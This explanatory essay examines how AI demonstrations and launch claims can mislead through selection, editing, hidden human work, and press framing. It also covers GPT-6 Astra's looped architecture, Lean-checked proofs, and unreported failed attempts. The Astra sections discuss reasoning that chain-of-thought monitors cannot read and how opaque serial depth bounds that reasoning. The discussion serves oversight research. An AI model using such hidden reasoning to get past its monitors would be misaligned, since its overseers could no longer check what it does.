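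Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, defended the video at a conference covered by Fortune (2023). "The video is completely real," she said, explaining that the prompts and responses were genuine and that Google had shortened parts. KSL's *Is Google's Gemini AI sizzle reel a little too good* notes that the video's description carried a notice about reduced delays and shortened replies. An opening caption also mentioned "showing it a series of images", which DailyAI's *Did Google cheat with the impressive Gemini demo video?* (2023) admits missing. But a viewer who had read the notice about delays would still have believed that Gemini was listening to a voice and watching a moving hand, only more slowly.

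### Tesla's car and other people's robots

Tesla released a video in October 2016 of a Model X driving through city streets and parking itself. According to This Is Tucson, the video opened with the text "The person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons." Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, promoted it as proof that the car needed no human input, and viewers could reasonably infer that Tesla had a self-driving car.

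Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, described under oath how Tesla filmed a video promoting self-driving. He testified in July 2022, in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. According to KSL's *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies*, Elluswamy said the car was not using technology Tesla had deployed. The team had chosen the route beforehand and mapped it in three dimensions. Drivers took over during test runs, and one car hit a fence while trying to park. Elluswamy said the aim was to portray what Tesla could build into the system, rather than what customers could get in 2016.

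In October 2024, Tesla's humanoid Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests at an event near Los Angeles. Musk told the guests that "Optimus is not a canned video," according to Understanding AI. That was true, but people familiar with the event told Bloomberg that the robots walked by themselves using AI while staff elsewhere controlled some of their other abilities and oversaw many of the conversations and other interactions (The Star, *Tesla Optimus Bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event*, 2024). Some guests found out by asking. Entrepreneur's *‘Not Yet Fully Autonomous’* reports that one robot behind the bar replied that a human was assisting it. The event was therefore decent evidence of what Optimus's legs and hands could do, but very weak evidence that software could tend a bar.

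In November 2025, the Chinese carmaker XPeng launched a humanoid robot, Iron, in Guangzhou. It walked so naturally that some of the audience decided it was a woman in a suit. Within 24 hours, an engineer cut open the covering on one of its legs in front of reporters, exposing wires, motors and a metal frame, and the robot walked off the stage (newmobility.news, *Xpeng cuts open Iron robot on stage*, 2025). A few sceptics then suggested that it was a person with a prosthetic leg, according to Dao Insights' *Chinese company creates humanoid robot so lifelike*.

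That seems far-fetched, but the sceptics were right that opening a leg reveals only what is in the leg. Kempelen had also opened doors to show the inside of his machine. More importantly, the same wires and motors would have been visible if someone had been steering the robot from another room. XPeng answered its audience's question about whether a person was inside, but cutting the leg could not show how much of the walk the robot controlled by itself.

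Remote control remained common in 2026. At IFA, an electronics fair in Berlin, humanoid robots drew crowds and went viral with boxing matches and dances. People with handsets were directing nearly all of them, according to Qué!'s *Los robots humanoides de IFA 2026 impresionan* (2026).

### Amazon's shops and Nate's checkout

Customers in Amazon's Just Walk Out shops pick up what they want, leave, and are billed afterwards. Many people assumed that cameras, sensors and software did everything in between. In April 2024, as Amazon was removing the technology from its US grocery stores, an earlier report by The Information, a technology news site, began to circulate widely. According to the report, more than 1,000 remote workers supported the system. *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores* reports that in mid-2022 the system needed about 700 human reviews for every 1,000 sales, against a target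 of 20 to 50.

*Amazon denies ‘Just Walk Out’ tech relies on humans watching on CCTV* reports that Amazon called it "erroneous" to say the shops relied on people watching remotely. Amazon said its workers annotated real and computer-generated shopping data to improve the system. In a post quoted by The Verge Today, Dilip Kumar, one of the technology's inventors, wrote that human reviewers are common wherever an AI system has to be accurate.

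The two accounts are closer than they sound. If the receipt arrives by email later, a reviewer can check the recording before it is sent, without watching the shopper live. A worker who corrects a bill before it goes out helps produce that bill, while one who labels old recordings for training helps build the system but has no part in that customer's bill. The reported figure of 700 reviews doesn't separate these two kinds of work or show how often a reviewer changed the result, so it cannot establish how well the software would have done alone.

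Nate was a shopping app advertised as using AI to complete a purchase on any retail website with one tap. Its founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $40 million from investors and told them that people stepped in only for "edge cases". *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, April 2025) announced an indictment alleging that the true automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines entered the orders by hand. Prosecutors also say that in 2021 Saniger had engineers write bots to handle some of the purchases, after telling people that Nate did not use bots.

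A customer who ordered trainers and received them would have had no reason to suspect any of this. An internal dashboard of automation rates could have distinguished software from a call centre, but prosecutors allege that Saniger restricted access to it and called the figures a trade secret. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission filed a parallel civil case. Saniger pleaded not guilty, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025).

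### What presenters leave out

These cases involve five kinds of omission, and several involve more than one.

| Omission | Example | What a label should give |
|---|---|---|
| Selection of occasions | Tesla's test runs in which drivers took over | The number of attempts and successes, and who chose which to show |
| Editing | Speech in place of Gemini's typed prompts, and shorter pauses | Cuts, playback speed and any replaced sound or pictures |
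| Hidden human work | The player in the Turk, the staff behind Optimus | Which actions people controlled or corrected, and how often |
| Prepared inputs | Gemini's hint and worked examples, Tesla's chosen route | The exact inputs, and whether the system had met the task or setting before |
| Undisclosed scaffolds | The bots that Nate allegedly used alongside its workers | The other software, tools and repeated attempts behind the result |

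The categories overlap. Tesla's map was both a prepared input and a tool that customers' cars lacked. An input can also contain unintended help. For example, Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, was responding to its questioners' movements.

Audiences also make mistaken assumptions that the presenter never suggested. Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of Agility Robotics, points out in Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* that people who see a humanoid robot dance assume it can do whatever a human dancer can do.

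### The arithmetic of selection

Selection deserves a calculation because it can mislead even when every second of the footage is genuine. Suppose a system succeeds at a task 5% of the time, and each attempt is independent of the others. The probability that it fails 60 times in a row is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 0.046. A presenter who films 60 attempts will therefore have at least one success to show with a probability of about 95%. For a success rate *p* and *n* attempts, the formula is:

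P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a system works on a small fraction *p* of attempts, it needs about 3/*p* attempts to have a 95% chance of producing a usable clip. A system that works 1% of the time needs about 300 attempts.

Suppose another system succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 5% for this one. If the presenter commits in advance to showing a single attempt, a success is 18 times as likely from the better system (0.90 divided by 0.05), so it is good evidence that the audience is watching the better one. If the presenter shows the best of 60 attempts, the better system is practically certain to produce a success and the worse one has a 95% chance, so the ratio falls to about 1.05, even though the clip could be identical.

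A demonstration can mislead its audience even when nobody is hiding anything. If sixty teams each film one attempt with a system that works 5% of the time and post the result, at least one attempt will probably succeed, and people will share that video.

A series of successes is much harder to get by luck if the presenter fixes the tasks in advance and shows every attempt without cuts. The system with a 5% success rate would complete ten tasks in a row about once in ten trillion tries. As with the hundred lists in Levesque's room, twenty successes in twenty such attempts would be strong evidence of a high success rate, here at least 86%.

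In October 2026, the Chinese robot maker Unitree released a launch video in which its H2-X humanoid kicked in a car door and did a flip after jumping from a platform about four metres high. The next day, the H2-X failed a side flip and lost part of a leg at a live event in Hangzhou, according to the Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026). The fall shows that the robot isn't perfectly reliable, which the video could not have shown. It doesn't prove that the video was unrepresentative, because a robot that lands nine flips in ten will still fall sometimes. Sixty attempts at a typed prompt cost very little, whereas sixty jumps from a four-metre platform might damage a robot many times, so showing only the best of many attempts is probably easier for people who demonstrate software.

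### What a demonstration can prove, and how to label it

One success is enough to prove that something is possible. If a company claims only that its robot can do a backflip, a single backflip proves the claim, even if the robot fell many times first. That can be valuable to engineers who doubted that anyone could do it. But the proof covers only what took place. Google proved that a model could recognise a game from three still pictures and a hint. Tesla proved that Optimus's body could hand over a drink with a person's help, which is useful to know about the hardware. Elluswamy described the 2016 video as a picture of what Tesla could build, which would be a fair defence if the opening text had said the video showed a prototype.

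Editing for length is also common and often harmless. A cookery programme can skip the hour in the oven without misleading viewers, because they aren't judging how fast the food cooks. An edit misleads when it changes something the audience is judging. Google's editing of the Gemini video changed how quickly the model seemed to answer and how well it seemed to follow speech and movement, which were the things that impressed viewers.

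An honest caption for that video might have read: "Gemini received still pictures and typed prompts, some with hints or worked examples. The spoken exchange is a recreation. We removed pauses and shortened replies. Gemini sometimes gets the cup game wrong." A better caption would also have given the number of attempts at each task.

Many robot makers publish videos without stating whether the robot was acting by itself. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten of their videos for such a statement. Three, all from the company Figure, stated that the robot was acting by itself, one was partly labelled, five had no statement, and Token Runner could not check the last. A missing label isn't evidence of remote control, but Dipam Patel, a robotics researcher whom Ars Technica interviewed, advises viewers not to assume autonomy unless the company or a research paper explicitly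 claims it. Patel would also ask about playback speed and whether the robot had practised in the same room.

Figure's own report of a test in September 2026, which Token Runner describes, comes closer to a proper claim about capability. The company tried its robots in thirty homes they had never been in, and counted an attempt as a failure if a person had to intervene for safety. The robots succeeded in 56% of attempts after the model had trained on videos of people, and in 9% without that training. A highlight reel could easily hide this difference, because with one independent attempt in each of thirty homes, even the 9% version would have a 94% chance of at least one success to film.

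Labels also have to be true. Nate's investors asked how much of the work was automated, and prosecutors allege that Saniger lied to them.

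## What press briefings and launch announcements reveal about methods

Nate's investors could ask how the app worked, but they had no way to check the answer. Reporters at a company's press briefing are usually in the same position, and many people learn about new AI models from what those reporters write.

### How a briefing works

Before a launch, a company often sends reporters its announcement under an embargo, an agreement not to publish until a set time. It may also offer an interview or a call with executives. The embargo gives reporters time to read the material and, if the terms allow it, consult outside experts. It also means the first stories usually appear before independent testers have had much time with the product.

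A company chooses which figures to include in a launch announcement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a language model released on 3 September 2026, gives scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of logic puzzles. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) also looked at an independent index of coding tasks, which Astra led, but not by much. Someone who read only the launch page would probably overestimate Astra's lead.

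Reporters can question a company's staff, but they often can't examine its systems. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters on a call that models' thoughts would keep getting harder to monitor. A reporter could ask him why, but could not inspect the weights or training records to see whether he was right. Timing also limits what reporters can ask. Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* appeared the day after the announcement, but the interviewer had recorded it beforehand and could not ask about anything users discovered after the launch.

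A briefing is good evidence of what a company claims. Precise questions can also get the company to disclose test conditions, such as the number of attempts or the tools in the scaffold. But answers at a briefing can't establish whether outsiders would get the same score, or which parts of the system produced it. Precise answers are still worth asking for, because someone may later be able to check them.

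### How closely news follows press releases

Sumner and colleagues measured the influence of press material in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (BMJ, 2014). They collected 462 press releases that leading British universities issued in 2011, the papers they described, and 668 news stories. They checked whether the releases and stories went further than the papers by giving more direct advice, presenting a correlation as a cause, or applying results from animals to people.

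| Type of exaggeration | Press releases containing it | News stories containing it when the release did | News stories containing it when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animals to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Much of the exaggeration in the news was already in the universities' press releases. This doesn't prove that the releases caused it, since press officers and reporters may both be inclined to exaggerate some findings. In a later randomised trial, Adams and colleagues (2019) reworded some health press releases to fit the evidence. Headlines tended to follow the releases' wording, although the effect was clear mainly where press offices had adopted the changes.

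Companies also strongly influence which AI stories appear. In *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), Brennen, Howard and Nielsen examined 760 articles about AI from six British news outlets and found that nearly 60% concerned companies' products, announcements or initiatives. The study predates ChatGPT, so the share may be different now. It also counted subjects rather than errors, so it doesn't show how accurate the articles were.

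### The o3 score on FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a reasoning model called o3 in a live video. Its researchers said that o3 had scored just over 25% on the FrontierMath benchmark and that no other model had passed 2%. Epoch AI, a research institute, had built the benchmark with more than sixty mathematicians and kept the problems private so that models could not learn the answers in training.

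People who watched the video had no reason to suspect that OpenAI had funded the benchmark or had access to most of its problems and solutions. Epoch revealed the funding on the day of the announcement, in a revised version of its paper, and later explained that its contract had prevented it from saying so earlier. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems and solutions, and it did not have access to a set that Epoch held back.

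OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, and Epoch measured its score at about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have got its higher score by using a stronger scaffold, more computing per problem, or a different set of problems. The earlier version of the benchmark had 180 problems, and Epoch's test had 290. The released model was also different from the December version. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, had tested the December version and said that the released one had been adapted for chat and other products.

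The two scores describe different models under different conditions, so they don't contradict each other. OpenAI's researchers had mentioned in the video that they used "aggressive" computing settings, but many people remembered only the 25%. The model, the computing and the problems may all have changed between the two tests, so the drop is not evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems, and nobody outside OpenAI could work out how much each change contributed.

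### Recurrent depth, step by step

Unlike the o3 dispute, which was about a capability, the dispute over GPT-6 Astra was about mechanism. It began with a leak. On 1 September 2026, two days before the release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique had improved the model's performance but would make it reveal less of its "thinking". Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, notes that the claim came from an anonymous source "with knowledge of Astra's development". The technique is called recurrent depth, or a looped transformer.

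A transformer is the type of network behind most language models. It consists of a stack of blocks, which many researchers simply call layers. In a standard transformer, the data for each token go through every block once. A looped transformer sends them through some or all of the blocks several times:

1. The numbers that represent the text pass through the blocks in order. Each block changes them, partly by drawing on information from earlier tokens.
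2. The results return to the first block of the loop and pass through the same blocks again. The weights are the same as before, but the numbers going in are different, so the results are different too.
3. Only after the last pass does the model produce a token, and the process then starts again for the next one.

Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model with published weights. It runs data through its 22 blocks twice, so it needs only enough memory for 22 blocks' weights but almost as much computing as a model with 44 separate blocks. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a model that can repeat a block as many times as its user wants, and ran it with up to 64 passes.

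Looping could shorten a chain of thought because a network can do only a limited amount of work before it produces a token. If a problem needs more work than that, the model can write down an intermediate result, which then enters the first block with the rest of the text. A second pass through the loop also sends an intermediate result back to an early block, but the model doesn't write it down.

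Raschka explains that a looped model can still write a chain of thought, because looping only adds hidden computation before each token, just as extra ordinary layers would. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model …*, therefore misled readers by saying that such a model's only output in natural language is its final answer. Semafor's headline, *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts* (2026), is also misleading, because every language model does most of its computation in numbers that no user sees. Astra might differ from earlier models in how much computation it can do between one written token and the next.

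### What outsiders could observe

Much of the public evidence comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on safety tests that was published with the model. OpenAI gave a second model Astra's chains of thought and asked it questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced an answer. The second model did worse than it had with chains from Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found that this was mostly because Astra wrote shorter chains that left out relevant evidence, and more often wrote almost nothing. In several of the tests, the difference largely disappeared when OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length.

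The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well Astra could solve competition mathematics without a chain of thought. It reported the result as a time horizon, which is how long people need to solve problems that the model gets right half the time. Astra's horizon was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head". But AISI warned that the estimate might be too high because of contamination, meaning that some of the problems could have been in Astra's training data.

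Subramani tried to avoid contamination by writing new questions that require several facts in a row. To answer one of them, a model has to work out which inventor gave Belgrade's airport its name, count the letters in that surname, and name the chemical element with that atomic number. Harder versions describe Belgrade as the last national capital down the Danube, and then describe the Danube indirectly as well. Both models had to reply with one word and no reasoning.

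| How the question identifies the city | Astra correct | Sol correct |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the last capital down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani ran 24 prompts and collected 540 answers from each model, and Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt. Memorised test questions can't easily explain that. The experiment relies on OpenAI's software, which reported that neither model used reasoning tokens. Astra's failures on the longer questions suggest that the report was right, since written reasoning would have made those questions much easier.

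However, the results don't confirm the 30-minute figure. Subramani estimates that most of the questions Astra often missed would take a person who knew the relevant facts less than two minutes to answer. Astra's ability to work without writing therefore varies a lot between tasks, and a time horizon for competition mathematics is not a general limit on its unwritten reasoning.

### Measuring computation between readable steps

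Within hours of The Information's report, Pachocki replied on social media. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the episode, quotes him as saying that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", OpenAI's model from 2023. Hashim takes this as evidence that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning, because GPT-4 could do little in one step.

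Depth in this sense is the number of operations that have to happen one after another. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, give a way to count them. They break a network down into simple operations and mark the points where it produces something a person can read. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path that doesn't pass through one of those points.

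Their small example has one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU units each, and one output. The first layer takes two steps, one to multiply the input by a weight and one to apply the ReLU. The second layer takes four steps, one to multiply, two to add four numbers, and one to apply the ReLU. The addition takes two steps because the network can add two pairs at the same time and then add the totals. The output takes three steps, one to multiply and two to add. The depth counts only steps that must happen one after another, so it is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

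Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider only networks of a reasonable size, because a large enough lookup table can represent any function at very little depth. For the largest of Google's Gemma 3 models, they calculated a depth of at most 11,662. Writing a longer chain of thought does not increase this figure, because each readable token ends one path and starts another.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose stricter rules for what counts as readable. A token qualifies if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand, and if no later change to the design turns it into a code for something else. In an earlier version of the work, Redwood Research, the safety organisation where they did it, gives an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

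depth ≈ layers × (4 log₂ *h* + log₂ *t* + 17)

Here *h* is the number of values that represent each token and *t* is the length of the text in tokens, with both logarithms rounded up. If *h* is 8,192 and *t* is 131,072, each layer adds 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86 operations. A model with 120 layers then has a depth of 10,320, and so does one with 60 layers that runs them all twice. (These figures are not comparable with the ones for Gemma, because the two groups allow different basic operations.)

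Pachocki's statement rules out the most alarming possibility, a model that runs through its layers hundreds of times before producing a word. We learn much less from it about how Astra differs from Sol. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's architecture, so Pachocki is comparing one unknown depth with another, and "within a factor of two" could mean half or twice as deep.

Even a moderate increase in depth could matter. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites an estimate from experiments on open-weight models that a model needs only about 1.3 times as many layers to double its time horizon without a chain of thought. Astra's horizon is 8.6 times Sol's, or about 3.1 doublings, which by this estimate would take 1.3³·¹, or about 2.3, times as many layers. If Sol had 0.8 times GPT-4's depth and Astra had 1.8 times, both would be within a factor of two of GPT-4, yet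 Astra would be 2.25 times as deep as Sol. There is no evidence that these are the real depths, and the estimate is shaky because the experiments had several confounding factors and repeating old layers probably helps less than adding new ones. But the statement about GPT-4 doesn't rule out depth as the main reason for Astra's improvement.

The same commentary quotes Geoffrey Irving, who consulted specialists in circuit complexity, the branch of mathematics this measure comes from. They told him a limit on depth is useful only if it is very low. Depth also measures how much unwritten computation a model could do in sequence, which may be more than it actually does.

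### Four explanations and how to separate them

Subramani suspects that the loops are responsible for the results on multi-step questions. If an ordinary network identifies the fact it needs only in a late layer, it can't look that fact up in an early layer without first writing some text. A second pass through the layers gives it another chance to look up the fact, and the loop carries back far more information than a single written token could. This would explain the results well, but Subramani had no way to change the number of passes and see whether the scores changed.

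Tomek Korbak, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the company believed the change came from a jump in intelligence, not from the architecture or direct training pressure on the chain of thought. 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, a Chinese translation of Raschka's long article, summarises a similar argument that a better model makes fewer mistakes and rechecks its work less often, so it needs a shorter chain of thought. Luna, a smaller model in the GPT-5.6 family, uses 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, and people don't treat this difference as evidence that Sol is hiding its reasoning.

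Raschka's argument explains short chains of thought well. It is less convincing for AISI's test, in which neither model could write out intermediate steps and Astra still solved much harder problems. *Astra is hard to monitor* estimates that Astra's general ability would have predicted a horizon of five to nine minutes, not 30.9. Subramani objects that "more intelligent" doesn't identify any mechanism that would let a network fit more steps into one pass. That is true, but there could be a mechanism that doesn't involve loops. For example, better training might let each layer do more useful work without any change in depth.

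Training could also have shortened the chains in other ways. *Astra is hard to monitor* suggests that Astra's training data may have included many texts about companies reading models' chains of thought, or that OpenAI may have accidentally put training pressure on the chains. The remaining possibility, contamination, could have inflated AISI's figure, but it would not explain Astra's success on Subramani's new questions. Several of these explanations may be partly right.

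| Explanation | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|
| Loops | The number of passes, and scores without a chain of thought for versions with and without loops |
| Greater ability | Chain length in models of equal ability but different depth |
| Training data or pressure on the chain | Chain length at successive stages of training, and with the suspect texts removed |
| Contamination | Scores on competition problems written after training ended |

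The comparison without loops would need two control models trained on the same data as Astra. If Astra had 60 layers and ran them twice, one control would run 60 layers once, and the other would run 120 separate layers once. If the 60-layer control wrote as little as Astra and did as well without writing, neither looping nor depth would be the cause. If only the 120-layer control matched Astra, the cause would be depth, and looping would matter only as a way to get that depth with fewer parameters. If neither matched it, the cause would be something about the looping itself. Training two more models of Astra's size would be extremely expensive, so OpenAI would probably have to use smaller ones. It could also run Astra with fewer passes, but a model that has always used two passes might simply work badly with one.

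### What OpenAI disclosed

The system card describes the model's behaviour in detail and includes unfavourable results, such as the shorter chains and AISI's findings. But its section on data and training is general and does not give the number of layers or passes. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* points out that Pachocki called the reporting "confused" but did not deny that Astra used recurrent depth. When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred him to Pachocki's post. Axios reports that OpenAI disputed The Information's account and said it had not intended the model to write less of its reasoning. Kahn, by contrast, reports that OpenAI researchers said they had limited looping to keep the reasoning legible.

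Three days after the release, Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* (2026) gave three reasons why chains of thought were becoming less useful for monitoring. Models' reasoning was increasingly mixed with communication and tool use that OpenAI has to supervise, models were getting better at influencing their own reasoning, and better pretraining (the initial training on huge amounts of text) had made them much smarter even without written reasoning. Pachocki did not discuss Astra's architecture or present an experiment that separated the effects of these three factors. A few days later, Redwood Research called the cause of Astra's decline unclear and said the public evidence was consistent with greater depth being a significant factor.

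Greenblatt also asked whether OpenAI could easily run Astra with many more passes than it currently uses. A low depth at launch would be less reassuring if the company could raise it later by changing a setting. Users can't find this out by testing the released model, because they can't change the setting.

Sheffield and colleagues want developers to report the depth of their models, a figure they could calculate before training begins. Depth would not change if ordinary training made a model's chains shorter or harder to read, so reporting it would help separate the effects of architecture from those of training. It could not replace tests of the chains. OpenAI's Joshua Achiam, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, objects to publishing technical methods in general because it helps other developers catch up. But a depth figure would reveal much less than a description of the architecture.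 The 60-layer model that runs twice and the 120-layer model that runs once would both have a depth of 10,320, so a competitor could not tell from the figure which design had been used.

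## Results that can be checked without knowing the method

A mathematician can check a proof by Astra without knowing how many passes the model makes through its layers, a number nobody outside OpenAI knows. A proof gives the reasons for its conclusion, so a reader who follows them doesn't have to trust the author. Some other outputs can also be checked on their own. Finding two factors of 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can check 83 and 97 by multiplying them.

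Checking a long proof is much harder than multiplying. In February 2026, OpenAI published a model's attempts at First Proof, a set of ten research problems in mathematics. The company initially believed the model had probably solved the second problem, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis (OpenAI, 2026). Experts can make this kind of mistake with any proof written in ordinary prose, so some mathematicians and companies now also write proofs in a form that a computer can check.

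### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs. A small program at its core, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step, however obvious, is derived by fixed rules from definitions, axioms and theorems it has already accepted. A proof that passes is correct whether a person or a language model wrote it, and regardless of how many attempts it took.

An author can leave a gap in a Lean proof by writing "sorry" in place of a missing proof, or by adding the missing claim as an axiom. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, and both kinds of gap appear in that list, so anyone can find them without reading the proof. In a comment on *A Modest Proposal* (2026), a blog post by Peter Woit of Columbia University, one reader worried that a million lines of Lean code behind an OpenAI proof might hide such an axiom. According to noze's *Ten mathematical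 results with a Lean certificate*, ten results that OpenAI released in the summer of 2026 rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. Anyone can also recheck those proofs with a separate tool, Comparator, which takes a file containing only the statement and confirms that the proof establishes exactly that statement.

Translating a proof into Lean can be a large project. Epoch AI gives the example of an OpenAI model's 18-page proof about distances between points, which became 1.2 million lines of Lean. Most of the extra length came from a deep theorem the proof relied on, which nobody had yet translated.

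### What people still have to check

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but people have to check that the statement means what its author intended, which can be tricky. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, and someone who forgets this may state a different theorem from the one they intended. A statement can also be true for an uninteresting reason. Lean would accept a proof that every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square, because no even prime is greater than 2.

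Checking the statements is still far less work than checking the proofs. For OpenAI's ten summer results, noze points out that a reader has to compare twelve formal statements with the mathematics instead of checking 249 pages of argument. The reader also has to check any new definitions the statements use. The file released with the results described them as "agent-reviewed", so human peer review had yet to begin at that point.

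The Navier–Stokes problem shows how much can depend on the exact statement being proved. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars to anyone who settles whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. Proving any one of the four statements in the official text settles the problem. Statements A and B say that smooth flows never break down when no outside force acts on the fluid. Statements C and D say that a flow can break down, and they allow a smooth outside force.

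In September 2026, an OpenAI system proved statements C and D of the Navier-Stokes prize problem, and Lean checked the proof. There is no mistake in the proof or the check, and the system solved the prize problem as written, since the official text includes statement C. But most experts had been thinking about fluids with no outside force, and that question remains open. "The most important problem is unsolved," the mathematician Luis Silvestre told Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* Three other mathematicians soon proved that OpenAI's method cannot work without a very contrived force.

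### The release of 6 October 2026

OpenAI announced on 21 September, in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, that the same unreleased model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems. Mathematicians could not yet check the proofs because OpenAI had not published them. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts reporting progress on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

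OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was publishing Lean versions of many of the proofs. Readers can rely on those proofs once they have checked the statements, but human readers still need to check every step of the others. OpenAI's notes with the manuscripts warned that results without Lean proofs might contain errors, according to Chen (2026) in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*.

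Within a day, OpenAI found a sign error that broke an argument in one manuscript. Two others relied on related constructions, so it withdrew all three and explained the flaw in each. It also revised 14 more, repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying assumptions, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). Three withdrawals out of 722 manuscripts is not an error rate, because hardly anyone could have read more than a few of them by then.

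Even so, the release established a large number of new theorems.

### Counting the attempts

The release is also evidence about what the model can do. If it made progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems, its rate of progress was about 9%, though progress is not always a full solution. This rate applies only to problems like the ones OpenAI chose. It would probably be lower for famous conjectures and higher for minor questions that few people had tried.

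Unless the number of attempts is known, the 372 results could have come from very different models. OpenAI puts the computing behind the average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chat service. If failed attempts used as much computing as successful ones, the total computing per success would also depend on the number of failures.

| Problems attempted | Success rate | Computing per success, including failures |
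|---|---|---|
| 400 | 93% | 3.2 hours |
| 4,000 | 9.3% | 32 hours |
| 40,000 | 0.93% | 320 hours |

OpenAI reported spending less than $2,000 on each of its ten summer results. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't revealed how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. If it had tried 100 problems at that price, the ten successes would have cost up to $20,000 each.

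A company that publishes only its model's successes can mislead readers about the model, just as a presenter who shows only the best of sixty robot videos can mislead viewers about the robot. If the successes are proofs checked by the program Lean, the theorems are still proved, however many failed attempts the company left out. Proofs in ordinary prose are less reliable because a reviewer can miss a fault. Suppose a model makes 4,000 attempts and 360 of them give correct proofs. A reviewer who accepts every correct proof and misses the fault in 1% of the others will accept about 36 faulty proofs, so roughly one accepted proof in eleven will be wrong. If the model had produced the same 360 correct proofs in only 400 attempts, about one in 900 would be wrong. A reader deciding how far to trust a proof that Lean hasn't checked therefore has good reason to ask how many attempts failed.

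Selection can also affect which statements get proved. If a few problems on a long list are worded with a loophole that makes them easy, a model is more likely to solve those than the rest, and Lean will accept the proofs.

### What the Advisory Group asked for

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) consists of nine mathematicians and physicists, including Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten, and is based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. OpenAI had approached some of them about forming an advisory board, but they set up an independent group instead. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) writes that members are unpaid and have signed nothing that limits what they can say publicly, apart from confidentiality requirements.

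The group received more than 600 replies to a survey of mathematicians and published its recommendations on 29 September as *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). The recommendations apply to results that nobody at the company yet understands. The table compares them with OpenAI's announcement of 6 October and with *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a page OpenAI published on 8 September, three weeks before the recommendations.

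| Recommendation | Release of 6 October | Navier–Stokes page |
|---|---|---|
| Cite related work and write clearly | Better citations and exposition promised for future releases | Write-up of the proof, and credit to two mathematicians for a related result |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI's own GitHub repository, with alternatives under consideration | OpenAI's own website |
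| Name the model | "Internal frontier model" | Unnamed model, more capable than Astra |
| Publish the prompts | Not mentioned in the announcement | Described but not quoted |
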